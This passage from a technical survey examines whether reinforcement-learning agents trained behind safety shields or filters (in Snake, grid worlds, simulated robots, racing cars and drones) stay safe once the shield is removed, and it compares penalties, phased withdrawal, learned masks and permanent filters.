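Without the filter, the robots also broke its rule by a wide margin. The rule limits how they may accelerate near an obstacle or each other, and they typically broke that limit by about 10 metres per second squared, in a simulation where a robot could accelerate by at most 6 along each axis. This failure is easier to miss than the one in Craftax, because a designer who tracked only whether the robots reached their goals would have seen a perfect score.

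### Snake with and without the shield

Violations matter more in the Snake experiments that Könighofer and colleagues published in 2022, because a snake that crashes loses the game. Two snakes share a maze. A player wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first, or by cutting off the other snake so that it crashes. If their heads collide, the game is a tie.

The agent chooses a corridor at each crossing. For each corridor, the shield calculates the lowest probability of a collision over the next 15 steps. A strict version of the shield blocks corridors with a risk above 1%, and a permissive version blocks only those above 50%. The informed versions also deduct 100 points for every corridor they block, whether or not the agent was about to choose it.

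One agent's rewards encouraged it to take risks. It gained 10 points for an apple and 100 for either kind of win, and lost 100 for a defeat and 50 for a tie. The researchers trained four copies for 270,000 steps each, then ran each copy for 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the strict shield.

| Shield in training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
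| None | 870 | 913 | 43 |
| Plain block, 1% limit | 698 | 906 | 208 |
| Informed, 1% limit | 776 | 919 | 143 |
| Informed, 50% limit | 741 | 925 | 184 |

With the strict shield on, no copy lost through a collision. They lost only when the opponent ate its apples faster, and chance could explain the differences between the copies. With the shield off, the copy that had trained without one won at least 94 more games than any other copy. That is far more than chance would produce in 1,000 games, but the results do not show how much the outcome would vary across repeated training runs.

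The baseline was not perfectly safe, since it won 43 more games with a shield than without one. Removing the shield reduced wins almost five times as much for the copy that had trained with a plain block.

The ranking was reversed in the training scores, where all the shielded copies earned more than the unshielded one because they rarely or never crashed. The researchers paused training every 10,000 steps to test the current policy without a shield, and in these tests the copy trained without one had fewer collisions.

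The shielded copies had also developed a riskier style of play. According to Könighofer and colleagues, all three concentrated on cutting off the other snake instead of eating apples and keeping clear. Cutting off an opponent requires getting close to it, which is dangerous without a shield but carries little risk with one. These agents may therefore have lacked more than knowledge of a few forbidden moves, because their whole strategy relied on the shield to make close encounters safe.

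### Why penalties for blocked moves did not close the gap

The penalties closed only part of the gap to the baseline, even though the agent lost as many points for a blocked corridor as for a defeat. With the strict limit, the informed copy won 78 more games without a shield than the copy with a plain block did, which is 45% of the gap.

Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalties came too early. An unshielded agent loses points for the move that makes it crash, but the shield looks 15 steps ahead and penalises moves that could lead to a crash later. At a crossing, a shielded agent may lose 100 points for choosing a corridor that looks empty, because the other snake could arrive before the agent gets out, and it never sees the crash that would connect the penalty with the danger.

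The unshielded agent can make that connection gradually, as the low value of the final move spreads back to the moves that led to it. It also gets practice at crossings where most exits are dangerous. The strict shield keeps its agent away from many of these.

The size of the penalty may also be a problem. The strict shield deducts 100 points whether a corridor's risk is 2% or 99%. Since a defeat loses the snake 100 points, a 2% risk should lower a corridor's value by only about 2 points, plus a small share of the rewards the snake would miss. An agent that receives the same penalty for both corridors learns that they are forbidden but not which is worse, and it needs to know that when every exit carries some risk.

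The permissive shield gives only partial protection. It lets the snake enter a corridor with a 40% risk of collision, so the copy trained behind it could crash and learn from the crash. When tested without a shield, that copy still won no more games than the one trained behind the strict informed shield. Some experience of crashing was evidently not enough to match the baseline, perhaps because the permissive shield still prevented the crashes that were most certain and therefore easiest to learn from.

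An agent whose rewards encouraged more caution was a partial exception. It earned 30 points for each apple and 100 for winning by eating apples, but nothing for cutting off the other snake, so it tended to keep its distance. It again failed to learn the safety rule with a plain block or the permissive informed shield, but after training with the strict informed shield, it had significantly fewer collisions once the shield was off.

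One possible reason is that the cautious agent's penalties and rewards encouraged the same behavior. It had nothing to gain from approaching its opponent, so a penalty for doing so only reinforced what it was already learning. For the risk-taking agent, the corridors that carried a 100-point penalty were often the ones that led to a win. The two agents also played on different maps, so the rewards may not be the whole explanation.

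### Phasing out the shield

Carr and colleagues found in 2022 that agents given some training behind a shield could become safer than an unshielded baseline. They used six tasks in which the agent has incomplete information about its position or surroundings. In one, a rover has to cross a grid without hitting an obstacle or running out of fuel, using only noisy readings of its position and battery. In others, an agent has to avoid robots it can see only at close range, or find its way through a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it started.

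The shield was a mask that the researchers computed from a map of the possible moves. They trained agents for 5,000 episodes with REINFORCE, a simple policy gradient method. Some agents had no shield, some had one throughout, and others had one for the first 1,000 episodes. For this last group, the researchers then either removed the shield suddenly or phased it out by applying it with steadily falling probability.

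| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Phased out | 27 | 5 |

These figures are averages over the six tasks. The original caption labels them violations "per episode", but according to the same caption, an agent can have at most one violation in an episode. The numbers make sense as totals over 5,000 episodes, in which case the unshielded agent broke the rule in 63% of its training episodes. The length of the period after learning is unclear, so the right-hand column is safer for comparing agents than for calculating rates.

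The agents whose shield was removed suddenly could not break the rule in their first 1,000 episodes, so all 1,867 of their violations must have come in the next 4,000, which is 47% of those episodes. Training with the shield had clearly not taught them to avoid harm. Most of what they learned about avoiding it probably came after the shield was removed, from breaking the rule.

The agents trained with a shield still ended up with half as many violations as those that had never had one. Carr and colleagues attribute this to what the agents learned about the task while shielded. In the maze, an agent moving at random without a shield crashed after about 12 steps. With the shield, it could not crash, and it reached the exit after about 47 steps on average. The shielded agents therefore found the reward and learned roughly how to reach it. After the shield was removed, they could lose that reward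 by crashing.

Phasing out the shield worked much better than removing it suddenly, by letting the agent make some mistakes. When the agent took a forbidden action with the shield off, it received any negative reward that followed, so the 27 violations in training were part of the method. They resemble the extra errors that people made when they learned arm movements with less guidance.

A rough example shows why so few mistakes might be enough. Suppose an agent would take a harmful action in 10% of its decisions without a shield. If the shield is off for 1% of decisions, the agent takes the harmful action about once in 1,000 decisions, and each time the penalty lowers that action's score. By the time the shield is off for half of all decisions, the score may be low enough to keep harmful choices rare. If the shield is instead removed all at once, the agent takes about 100 harmful actions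 in its next 1,000 decisions unless it learns very quickly.

Removing the shield suddenly may also damage what the agent already knows. REINFORCE adjusts the probability of every choice in an episode according to the reward that followed it. When an episode ends in a crash, the update makes the good moves before it less likely too. An occasional crash among many successes does little harm, but a long run of crashes could undo much of the skill the agent learned with the shield.

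The low figures for phasing out the shield may overstate what the agents learned, for two reasons. First, the shield was still on for part of the period in which the 27 violations occurred, so it prevented some mistakes that the agent would have made by itself. The 5 violations after learning are better evidence that the agent had learned to avoid violations itself. Second, the agents kept a state estimator, a program that used the same map to work out every position the agent might be in. It did not block anything, but part of the knowledge needed for safety remained outside the agent after the shield was removed.

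### Why the Snake study and the partial-vision study disagree

Könighofer and colleagues tested a shield-trained policy with no further learning, while Carr and colleagues let their agents keep learning for up to 4,000 episodes without full protection and then counted violations. Carr and colleagues' result therefore shows that shielded training is a good start for later learning, but agents could still be unsafe when the shield is first removed. The 47% violation rate after sudden removal suggests that they were.

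Continued learning cannot fully explain the result, because the unshielded baseline also had 5,000 episodes to learn and still ended with twice as many violations as the agents whose shield was removed suddenly. That baseline was much weaker than the unshielded baseline in Snake, which won 87% of its games.

One likely reason is that the agents could not see enough. The Snake agent received the complete map, with both snakes and all the apples, but an unshielded agent in the maze of traps might know only that it was on one of several squares. Carr and colleagues describe a case in which moving south was the best choice from most of the possible squares but led into a trap from another. The agent estimated a value of 784 for moving south, higher than for any other direction, so it moved south and crashed.

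Another experiment in the same study supports this explanation. When the researchers let the agents see everything, REINFORCE quickly learned the best policy in all six tasks, even without a shield, so shielded training would have had little advantage left. If they had suddenly removed the shield under those conditions, the result might have looked more like the one in Snake.

Rewards were also harder to find in the six tasks than in Snake. A Snake agent gets points for every apple, so it soon learns that a longer game is worth more, but most of the reward in the six tasks comes only at the end. Shielding helped most in tasks where success was rare without it and common with it. In one task, the agent has to reach a door while a faster robot chases it. An agent moving at random reached the door about 1% of the time without the shield and only 8% with it, and the shielded agents learned hardly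 better than the unshielded ones.

The rewards also treated harm differently. In Snake, the agent lost 100 points and the chance of a win whenever it collided with the other snake's body. In the rover task and the task with the door, the only reward was 10 points for reaching the goal. An unshielded agent that had never reached the goal scored zero whether it crashed or not, so it learned nothing from crashing. Once it had reached the goal, crashing in later episodes meant missing out on the 10 points, but the risk could still be worth taking. When episodes were very short, the unshielded rover earned more than the shielded one by risking running out of fuel.

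A baseline agent trained without a shield can score poorly and still be safe. In a task that required crossing a large grid past patrolling robots, the unshielded agent learned to wait in a corner that the robots could not reach. It lost a point for every step and scored about −100, when the best possible score was 991. Averages over all six tasks combine agents like this one, which were safe but useless, with others that crashed constantly.

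Other research shows how much unshielded baselines vary. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), an unfiltered agent's total violations levelled off during training, which means it was learning to avoid them. The unshielded agent on Pranger and Könighofer's lava grid never stopped falling in. Shielded training looks harmful or unnecessary when compared with an agent that learns to avoid violations on its own, but helpful when compared with one that doesn't.

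The two studies' results are compatible if shielding has two separate effects. It prevents an agent from learning directly about the actions it blocks, which leaves the agent unsafe once the shield is removed. It also keeps the agent from failing before it can find the reward. In tasks like Snake, where an unshielded agent can find the reward, only the harm from shielding shows up. In tasks where most unshielded episodes end in failure, the benefit can outweigh the harm, especially if the agent can learn what it missed from a few mistakes after the shield is removed. Neither study ran the other's test on its own agents, so the evidence is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it.

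### What grid worlds and games cannot show

The unshielded agents in the six tasks could break the rule more than 3,000 times because violations in the simulator did no harm, and the program started a new episode after each one. Nobody could train such a baseline on a real vehicle, and even the 27 violations that phasing out the shield required might be too many. The experiments show how different kinds of training compare when mistakes are harmless, which is useful if a simulator is accurate enough to train in, but not if even the first real mistake must be prevented.

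In these experiments, the harm also fell on the agent. A snake that crashes loses the game, and a rover that hits an obstacle never reaches its goal, so an unshielded agent can learn to be careful by trying to earn more reward. Many real harms fall on other people and don't affect the task, as when a delivery robot takes a shortcut that frightens pedestrians. Unless the reward counts that harm, an unshielded agent would not learn to avoid it either, and would not have the advantage it had in Snake.

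The six partially observable tasks were small, with between 37 and 5,976 states, and their safety rules were exact. The researchers could compute a correct shield for each task within a few minutes. The REINFORCE agents used a network with a single hidden layer of 100 units and knew nothing about traps or collisions before training. Their results are weak evidence of how a large network would behave if it had already learned what a collision is from other data.

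The three early studies also tested their agents on the same kinds of task used in training. An agent that avoids traps on a familiar grid may have learned something general about traps, or only which moves to make on that grid.

The number of test games limits how rare a harm the tests can detect. If an agent plays 1,000 independent games without a violation, its true violation rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. That rate would be excellent in Snake, but self-driving cars with the same rate would have about three accidents in every 1,000 trips.

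## Training that tells the agent what was blocked

In Snake, penalties from an informed shield closed less than half of the gap to the unshielded baseline, but that shield deducted 100 points however great the danger. Other methods give the agent more to learn from, such as a penalty that grows with the size of the mistake, a limit on rescues, or a corrected action to copy.

### A filter with a graded penalty

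The filter in Yang and colleagues' robot world uses a barrier function, h, which is positive where the robot is safe, zero at the boundary and negative once the robot has broken the rule. In that world, h is the gap between the robot and the nearest wall or obstacle. The rule that h must not shrink faster than αh becomes a condition on the robot's velocity v:

a · v ≥ b, where a = ∇h and b = −αh.

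The vector a points in the direction in which h grows fastest, which is straight away from the nearest obstacle. If a proposed velocity fails the condition, the filter replaces it with

v_safe = v + (b − a · v) a / |a|².

Suppose the robot is half a metre from a wall and α is 2, so it may approach at no more than 1 metre per second. Its proposed velocity is 3 metres per second towards the wall and 1 along it. Then a · v is −3 and b is −1, so the formula adds 2 metres per second away from the wall. The robot now approaches at 1 metre per second and still moves along the wall at 1. Because the correction is a single formula, the computer does not have to solve an optimisation problem at every step, which saves a lot of time when 4,096 copies of the world run in parallel.

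The condition assumes that the robot can adjust its velocity continuously, but a simulator updates it in steps. Yang and colleagues proved that if each step lasts Δt, the gap after k steps is at least (1 − αΔt)ᵏ times the original gap, minus an error that disappears as the steps get shorter.

The filter alone gives the robot no reason to change its proposals, so Yang and colleagues added a penalty:

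min(a · v − b, 0) + exp(−|v − v_safe|² / σ²) − 1.

The first term measures how far the proposal exceeds the speed limit. The rest falls from 0 towards −1 as the correction gets larger. A safe proposal receives no penalty. With the paper's settings, a weight of 100 and σ = 0.5, the penalty would be about 300 points for the proposal in the example and about 14 for one only 0.1 metres per second too fast. A step of progress towards the goal earned at most 20 points. The penalty depends on what the robot proposes, so the robot can receive it without hitting anything.

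### Whether the filter or the penalty did the teaching

Yang and colleagues trained robots with every combination of filter and penalty. The table gives the share of 1,000 random test worlds in which each robot reached its goal with no filter running.

| | No penalty in training | Penalty in training |
|---|---|---|
| No filter in training | 51.4% | 91.9% |
| Filter in training | 38.7% | 92.7% |

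The penalty raised success by about 40 percentage points without the filter and by 54 with it. The filter lowered success by about 13 points when there was no penalty and made almost no difference when there was one (91.9% versus 92.7%, a gap of eight worlds out of 1,000 that could easily be chance). The robots therefore seem to have learned mostly from the penalty, while the filter prevented violations during training. Both robots that trained with the filter learned quickly, and the penalty-only robot could crash as it trained.

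The robot trained with both the filter and the penalty is good evidence that an agent can learn to avoid a violation without committing it. Without the filter, it did at least as well as a robot that had received the same penalty and could crash during training. But it needed a detailed measure of danger, which the designers calculated from the exact distance to every obstacle. It also hadn't learned everything the filter could do, since turning the filter on prevented about six more failures in every hundred worlds and raised its success rate to 99.0%. The filter-only robot did almost as well with the filter on, at 98.8%, but was 54 percentage points behind with the filter off.

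This penalty probably taught more than the one in Snake because it came at the moment of the mistake and grew with the excess speed. A robot that slowed down a little lost fewer points, even if it was still going too fast.

### Noise and a humanoid robot

Yang and colleagues also trained robots with random disturbances to their velocity, scaled to 20% of the maximum speed. When tested without a filter, the robot trained with both filter and penalty reached its goal 91.7% of the time, one percentage point less than before. The penalty-only robot's success rate fell by more than four points, to 87.6%. The filter may therefore have helped the robot learn to cope with disturbances. The difference is larger than chance would usually produce in 1,000 test worlds, but Yang and colleagues do not report how much results varied between training runs.

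They then trained a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, in simulation with the filter and penalty, and ran it in the real world with no filter and no further training. When it received commands to walk into obstacles, it changed its velocity to avoid them.

For stairs, the barrier function was the distance between the swinging foot and the face of the next step. The robot could not see the stairs, so it had to judge them from how its body moved. It climbed concrete stairs outdoors and steps 30 centimetres high indoors. A robot trained without the filter and penalty caught its foot on the high steps and stumbled.

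These trials show that the learned behaviour can carry over from simulation to a physical machine, but not how reliably, because Yang and colleagues give no success rates for the hardware. They also did not test a humanoid trained with only the penalty, so the comparison cannot separate the penalty's effect from the filter's.

### Teaching a network when an action is valid

Zabounidis and colleagues taught a masked network to recognise when an action was valid, whereas a penalty makes an action less attractive. Their masked agents' performance had collapsed without the mask because the network barely distinguished valid from invalid states. This confusion did not hurt performance while the mask was on.

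They added a small classifier for each action to the network's last shared layer. Each classifier predicts whether its action is valid in the current state, and it learns from the same rule that produces the mask. Its errors also train the shared layers, which therefore have to represent whatever makes the action valid. The correlation between the network's representations of states where an action is valid and states where it is not fell from at least 0.8 to about 0.4.

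After training, the classifiers' predictions replaced the true mask. In Craftax, the largest network scored 43.2 with predicted masks, compared with 43.9 for an agent trained without a mask and −0.9 for a masked agent with no classifier. Two smaller types of network scored 36.4 and 28.6 with predicted masks, compared with 36.7 and 26.9 for agents trained without masks.

The results depended heavily on how the classifiers were trained. An earlier version focused on the cases hardest to classify, and with it the largest network scored only 21.2. The better version gave more weight to errors that would change what the agent did, so wrongly ruling out an action the agent was about to choose counted far more than an error about an action it would never choose.

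This agent still relies on a shield, because it consults a learned mask at every step. The true mask had also blocked direct training on its scores for invalid actions, so the agent might collapse like the others if the learned mask were removed too. But the agent can now work out the mask from its own observations and no longer needs an outside rule. Engineers can also inspect and correct the mask predictions, which they cannot do when the knowledge is spread through a policy's scores.

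The learned mask was about 99% accurate. Craftax has 43 actions, so if errors were independent and equally likely for every action, about 35% of states would contain at least one error. Replacing the true mask with the learned one lowered the largest network's score from 48.8 to 43.2. A wrongly permitted action in Craftax usually just wastes a turn, but the same error rate could be unacceptable in a setting where such an action caused a crash.

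### How discouraging an action can suppress it where it is needed

Training without a mask has the opposite problem. An agent that learns that an action is wrong in many places may also avoid it in the one place where it is right, as happened with the staircase in Craftax.

Zabounidis and colleagues' theorem concerns an action a that is wrong in every state the agent has visited but right in a state s* that it has not yet reached. It has two conditions. In each visited state, the action must be worse than the best valid alternative. The network's description of s* must also overlap with its descriptions of the visited states, weighted by how strongly training discourages the action in each. If all n actions start out equally likely, then before the agent first reaches s*,

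π(a | s*) ≤ e^(−K) / n,

where K is the total amount by which training has lowered the action's score in s*.

The proof tracks the average update. In a visited state, the score of a changes in proportion to π(a) times its advantage, which is its value minus the average value of the policy's choices. A wrong action has a negative advantage, so its score falls, and the shared weights carry part of that drop over to s*. The changes to all the scores add up to zero, so the other scores rise in total. The softmax denominator therefore cannot drop below its starting value, and the probability of a shrinks at least as fast as e^(−K).

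A total fall of 5.4 in the score is enough to produce the staircase action's drop from 2.3% to 0.01%.

A bonus for random choices puts a floor under the probability, but the floor can be extremely low. The theorem guarantees only

exp(−r_max / (β(1 − γ))),

where r_max is the largest possible reward and β is the size of the bonus. If r_max is 1, γ is 0.99 and β is 0.01, the guaranteed minimum is e^(−10,000).

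For safety, the most worrying case is an action that is nearly always wrong but occasionally essential. For example, braking hard is a mistake on almost every stretch of road, and a car that has learned this may be very unlikely to brake hard when a pedestrian steps out. An informed shield could cause the same problem, because its penalties also lower the action's score. The classifiers avoid the problem by learning where the action is valid without making it less likely. The theorem covers agents that choose from a list of actions, so it does not directly apply to Yang and colleagues' robot, which chose from a continuous range of velocities.

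### Ending the episode when the shield steps in

If an agent can keep earning reward after a rescue, that reward may outweigh the penalty for being rescued. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) removed this incentive in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* by treating each rescue as the end of the episode.

The shield has a backup policy, such as braking to a stop. For each proposed action, the shield estimates the probability of a later violation, and the backup takes over if that probability exceeds the backup's own by more than a threshold η. The agent's training data records the blocked action as leading to a final state with a reward of −1, and nothing that happens after the takeover counts. The agent therefore loses all the reward it could still have earned, as it would in a real crash.

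Wagener and colleagues proved a guarantee for the agent without its shield. If the risk estimates are exact and η is zero,

risk without the shield ≤ risk of the backup policy + ε,

where ε is the difference between the agent's return and the best possible return in the altered task. A positive threshold adds up to η / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 0.001 per action could add 10 percentage points to the risk.

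The bound is useful only if ε is very small. When each step can earn up to 1 point and γ is 0.99, the total return can approach 100. An agent that falls just 1 point short of the best return has an ε of 1, so the bound allows a violation in every run. A larger penalty tightens the bound, because the proof divides ε by the penalty. With a penalty of 100, the same shortfall would add at most 1 percentage point.

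The price of a larger penalty is a weaker guarantee on performance. The bound on lost return is

(penalty + 1 / (1 − γ)) × P + ε,

where P is the probability that the policy used for comparison would trigger the shield. If P is 1%, raising the penalty from 1 to 100 roughly doubles the first part of the bound, from 1 point to 2. If the best policy often does things that a cautious shield forbids, the agent may learn to avoid harm but do its job badly.

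The guarantee also requires the shield to leave at least one permitted action in every state. Otherwise, the agent can enter a state where a penalty is unavoidable, and it may learn to do so if the reward it earns on the way outweighs the penalty.

An experiment with a simulated running robot, the half-cheetah, suggests that this condition matters. The robot earned reward for speed but had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. One version of the shield predicted the height only one action ahead. The robot trained behind it had no violations in training but was consistently unsafe once the shield was off. Wagener and colleagues think this shield probably left some states with no permitted action. A second version planned several steps ahead, and robots trained behind it were consistently safe without it. Both versions penalised blocked actions in the same way, so a penalty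 does not guarantee that a robot learns to stay safe on its own if the shield steps in too late.

### Limiting the number of rescues

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, 2020) treats the shield as a teacher who rescues a student, the agent. A rescue moves the student to a safe state without directly affecting its reward, but the student has to keep its expected number of rescues per episode below one limit and its violations below another. If the student exceeds a limit, the training algorithm raises the penalty until the student complies.

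Without the teacher, the student can fail in states where the teacher used to rescue it, or in states where the teacher could not have helped. Turchetta and colleagues proved that if the limits on rescues and violations add up to no more than the acceptable number of violations, any policy that meets both limits is acceptable without the teacher. For example, a student that meets limits of 0.03 rescues and 0.01 violations per episode would have at most 0.04 violations per episode by itself. As with Wagener and colleagues' guarantee, the learning algorithm must still find a policy that meets the limits.

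They also found that the kind of rescue affects what the student learns. In a grid world with a frozen lake, one teacher moved the student back one step, and another sent it back to the start. Students that were always sent back to the start did not explore enough to reach the goal. Those that were always moved back one step found the goal but then stopped improving, because they could recover from mistakes in ways that would be impossible without the teacher. Students did best when they began with the one-step rescue and later switched to being sent back to the start.

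A second experiment used Lunar Lander, a game in which the student must land a spacecraft without sensing its distance from the rugged ground. The teacher could keep the craft inside a narrow or a wide funnel above the landing pad. The best sequence began with the narrow funnel and switched to the wide one once the student was doing well. The table gives averages for ten students per method.

| Training | Successful landings without teacher | Failures without teacher | Failures during training, per student |
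|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 90.1% | 7.9% | 1,228.8 |
| Narrow funnel only | 72.4% | 30.0% | 1.0 |
| Wide funnel only | 81.4% | 17.6% | 3.4 |
| Narrow, then wide | 88.4% | 10.5% | 1.6 |

Students trained with a single kind of teacher failed two to four times as often as the unshielded baseline once the teacher was gone. Changing teachers removed most of that difference, with fewer than two failures in training instead of more than 1,200.

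Phasing out a shield, as Carr and colleagues did, lets some of the agent's mistakes take effect during training. Here, a teacher was present throughout, and only the form of its help changed. Gradual withdrawal may therefore require far fewer real mistakes than the results on phasing out suggest.

Turchetta and colleagues found the sequence by training a series of earlier students and adjusting it after each one. The sequence also worked for students with noisy sensors, who failed 10.5% of the time, compared with 11.8% for similar students without a teacher. A sequence found in simulation might therefore be useful for a physical robot that differs somewhat from the simulated ones, although the researchers did not test this.

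### When the agent forgets the penalty

An agent that has learned to avoid an action can unlearn this if it keeps training. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched an agent play Atari games, blocked any move that was about to cause a catastrophe, and penalised the agent for trying it. After a few hours, a program trained to imitate the person's decisions took over.

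In Pong, a simple tennis game, moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen counted as a catastrophe. The agent mastered the game without causing one. But it still attempted the forbidden move in about one episode in a hundred, and each attempt would have been a catastrophe without the shield.

The attempts ceased when Saunders and colleagues stopped the network from learning and had it always take its top-scoring action. If the network kept learning, the attempts continued even when it always took that action. They concluded that the agent was forgetting, because once it rarely tried the forbidden move, it rarely received the penalty, and training on other moves gradually overwrote what it had learned. Another agent that was penalized but not blocked from causing catastrophes also never stopped completely, so blocking was not the cause.

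An agent may therefore pass a shield-off test and later become unsafe if its training continues. Occasional reminders could help if they do not require real violations. While the shield is running, it can provide these reminders by penalising each new attempt at a violation. After the shield is removed, they have to come from actual harm or stored examples.

Later work on robots has made fuller use of human interventions. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a method called RLIF, in which the robot receives a negative reward when a person takes control. The robot learns from the intervention itself, so the person's actions don't need to be especially good. In another method, HIL-SERL, the robot stores the person's corrections and trains on them repeatedly, both as demonstrations and as part of its own experience.

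### Learning from the corrected action

A penalty signals that the agent's proposal was bad, but a filter can also supply a better action. Gadipudi and colleagues trained their robots to copy the filtered actions and gave extra weight to steps where the filter intervened. A step with a correction as large as the robot's maximum acceleration counted up to six times as much as a step with no correction. They also penalised the policy for breaking the filter's conditions, mainly to make it more precise near the limit.

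In *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, Cao and Borrelli (2026) taught a network to drive a simulated racing car by copying an expert program. The expert was fast but broke the safety rule in 31 of 120 runs. A filter could correct its actions, but Cao and Borrelli wanted the network to drive just as fast and safely without one.

Their method alternates between two kinds of training step. One moves the network's actions towards the expert's. The other, which they repeat several times, runs the network's own actions through the filter and moves them towards the corrected versions. When run without a filter after training, the network broke the rule in 1.0% of runs, compared with 15.3% for a network that only copied the expert. The two networks had almost the same lap times.

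A network trained to copy a filtered expert did not work as well. It was slower and still broke the rule in 6.7% of runs, although the actions it copied were safe. A network rarely copies every action exactly, and plain copying treats an error that leaves the safe range like any other error. Cao and Borrelli's safety steps push specifically against errors that leave the safe range, and they also cover some states the expert gave no example for. Violations rose to 6.1% when Cao and Borrelli calculated the corrections only once per block of safety steps, instead of after every small change to the network.

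They also tried adding a penalty for unsafe actions to the copying objective. At its best weight, this gave violations in 5.8% of runs. One reason is that the penalty depended on the square of the distance from the safe range, so it almost vanished at the boundary, where the expert's example could still pull the network outwards. At the point where the two forces balance,

distance outside the safe range = strength of the pull / weight of the penalty.

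Doubling the penalty's weight halves the distance but never makes it zero. In a simpler control problem, raising the weight from 10 to 1,000 reduced violations from 49% to 1% of runs. But in the racing task, raising it from 0.1 to 10 increased them from 5.8% to 20.7%, so a larger penalty is not reliably safer. Part of Yang and colleagues' penalty is proportional to the excess speed, so the incentive to reduce the excess stays strong even when it is small.

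Cao and Borrelli proved that, under certain conditions, their method brings the network's actions into the safe range in every training state, but the racing task did not meet those conditions. The filter needed to correct actions in only 6 to 7.5% of the states used in the safety steps, and most of the resulting change was to the network's actions in other states.

The benefit seems to have come largely from where the car drove while collecting data. When Cao and Borrelli trained new networks by plain copying on data from a run with safety steps, the networks broke the rule in 3.6% of runs, compared with 30.6% for networks trained on data from a run without them. Retraining made the results less consistent, but the gap is still large. The corrections apparently led the car into states where the expert's example was safer to follow.

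Here the filter mainly supplied corrections rather than protecting the car during training. In tests without the filter, the car broke the rule in nearly every run during the first 90 of the 300 training rounds. The method would therefore need a separate shield if the car had to learn on a real track. Cao and Borrelli also recommend keeping a filter as a fallback after training, because their proof covers only the states in the training data.

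## Systems that keep the shield in operation

Shield dependence is a problem only if the shield will sometimes be off. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) accepts that an agent may come to depend on its filter and perform badly without it, but argues that this does not matter if the filter stays on after training. The Snake agents give this view some support, since they all performed about equally well with the strict shield on, however they had trained. If the shield stays on permanently, it matters whether it makes an agent worse at its task and how much safety it can guarantee.

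### Why a perfect filter need not reduce performance

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* contains a theorem from October 2025 about the cost of a permanent filter. As with the original shields, an action counts as safe if it can lead only to states from which some policy can still avoid failure for ever. A perfect filter φ meets two conditions:

- φ(s, a) is a safe action, whatever action a the agent proposes.
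- φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already safe.

The agent trains in a filtered world, where proposing action a in state s has the effects and reward of φ(s, a). The filter leaves safe actions unchanged, so a policy that takes only safe actions earns the same return in the filtered world as outside it. No other policy can beat the best of these, because the filter turns every proposal into a safe action. The best return in the filtered world is therefore that of the best safe policy. If training gets within ε of that return, the agent and filter together come within ε of the best safe policy.

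As with the supervised car on the cliff road, the best policy may depend completely on the filter, so the same filter has to stay on after training.

The result also assumes that every training episode starts in a safe state, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the rewards nor the workings of the environment change over time. It compares the agent with the best safe policy, not with one that is free to take risks, and gives no estimate of how long training will take. If a filter forbids some safe actions, it may rule out the best safe policy, and more training will not recover the loss.

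The experiments used a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of tasks for safe learning. In one task, the car had to reach a goal inside a walled square with four pillars. In the other, it earned reward for driving fast around a circle without crossing the walls. Exact methods for computing a perfect filter can handle at most about six continuous state variables, and the car's observations had more than 40, so the researchers trained neural networks to approximate the filter.

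One filter relied on a network's estimate of whether the car was safe. Some violations still occurred, but fewer than with either of two methods that had no filter. Another simulated each proposed action followed by a fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could then reach a state known to be safe, such as a standstill. With this filter, no violations occurred in either task over five training runs.

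Filtered agents earned at least as much reward as unfiltered ones. On the circle, the agent with the simulating filter also learned faster and earned significantly more, probably because it did not waste training on crashes. But the filter could predict the car's movements well because the car was simulated, and it relied on the car being safe once stopped, whereas an aircraft in flight cannot stop.

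### Training a drone with the filter it will keep

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight in five seconds. The position limits were 5% smaller than the figure, so the drone could not follow the figure exactly without breaking them. At each step, the filter planned 20 steps ahead and searched for the smallest correction that would still let the drone reach a safe state.

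During training, the researchers filtered the drone's actions, deducted a penalty proportional to the squared size of each correction, and started episodes only in states from which the filter could find a safe plan. The table compares this combination with ordinary training. The return measures how closely the drone followed the figure and has a maximum of 250.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps that broke a limit |
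|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 per violation | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| Filter, correction penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

The drone that trained with no filter or penalty lost about 10% of its return when the researchers added the filter. It had never learned to allow for the filter's corrections, and the two worked against each other. Adding a filter only at the end can therefore reduce performance.

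With a penalty weight of 1, the drone performed best with the filter and could hardly fly the figure without it. Raising the weight to 10 removed this dependence almost completely and lowered the filtered return by only 3.4 points, much less than the variation between runs. A designer who plans to keep the filter can therefore make the agent less dependent on it with little loss of performance. However, the return without a filter doesn't measure safety. Every version of the drone broke the limits when the filter was off, though a heavier penalty meant fewer violations.

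In flights with a real drone, the version trained with the filter and a weight of 1 scored 316.1 out of 375. Drones trained without a filter scored 263.5 with no penalty and 311.7 with a penalty for violations, so an ordinary penalty gave most of the benefit without the filter.

### Robots that learn to work with their filter

In September 2026, *Turning Safety into Competence* reported a harder test, in which an opponent tries to exploit the robot's caution. Two four-legged robots start at opposite ends of a small field, and each tries to reach the other's line. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

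The researchers trained a filter against an opponent that tried to make the robot fail, then trained the playing policies with the filter on. The policies received no description of the filter and no penalty for corrections, so they could learn about it only from its effects. These robots won 76.5% of their simulated games and avoided violations in 90.0%. Robots trained with the best rival method, which ended a training episode whenever a violation occurred, won 56.0%.

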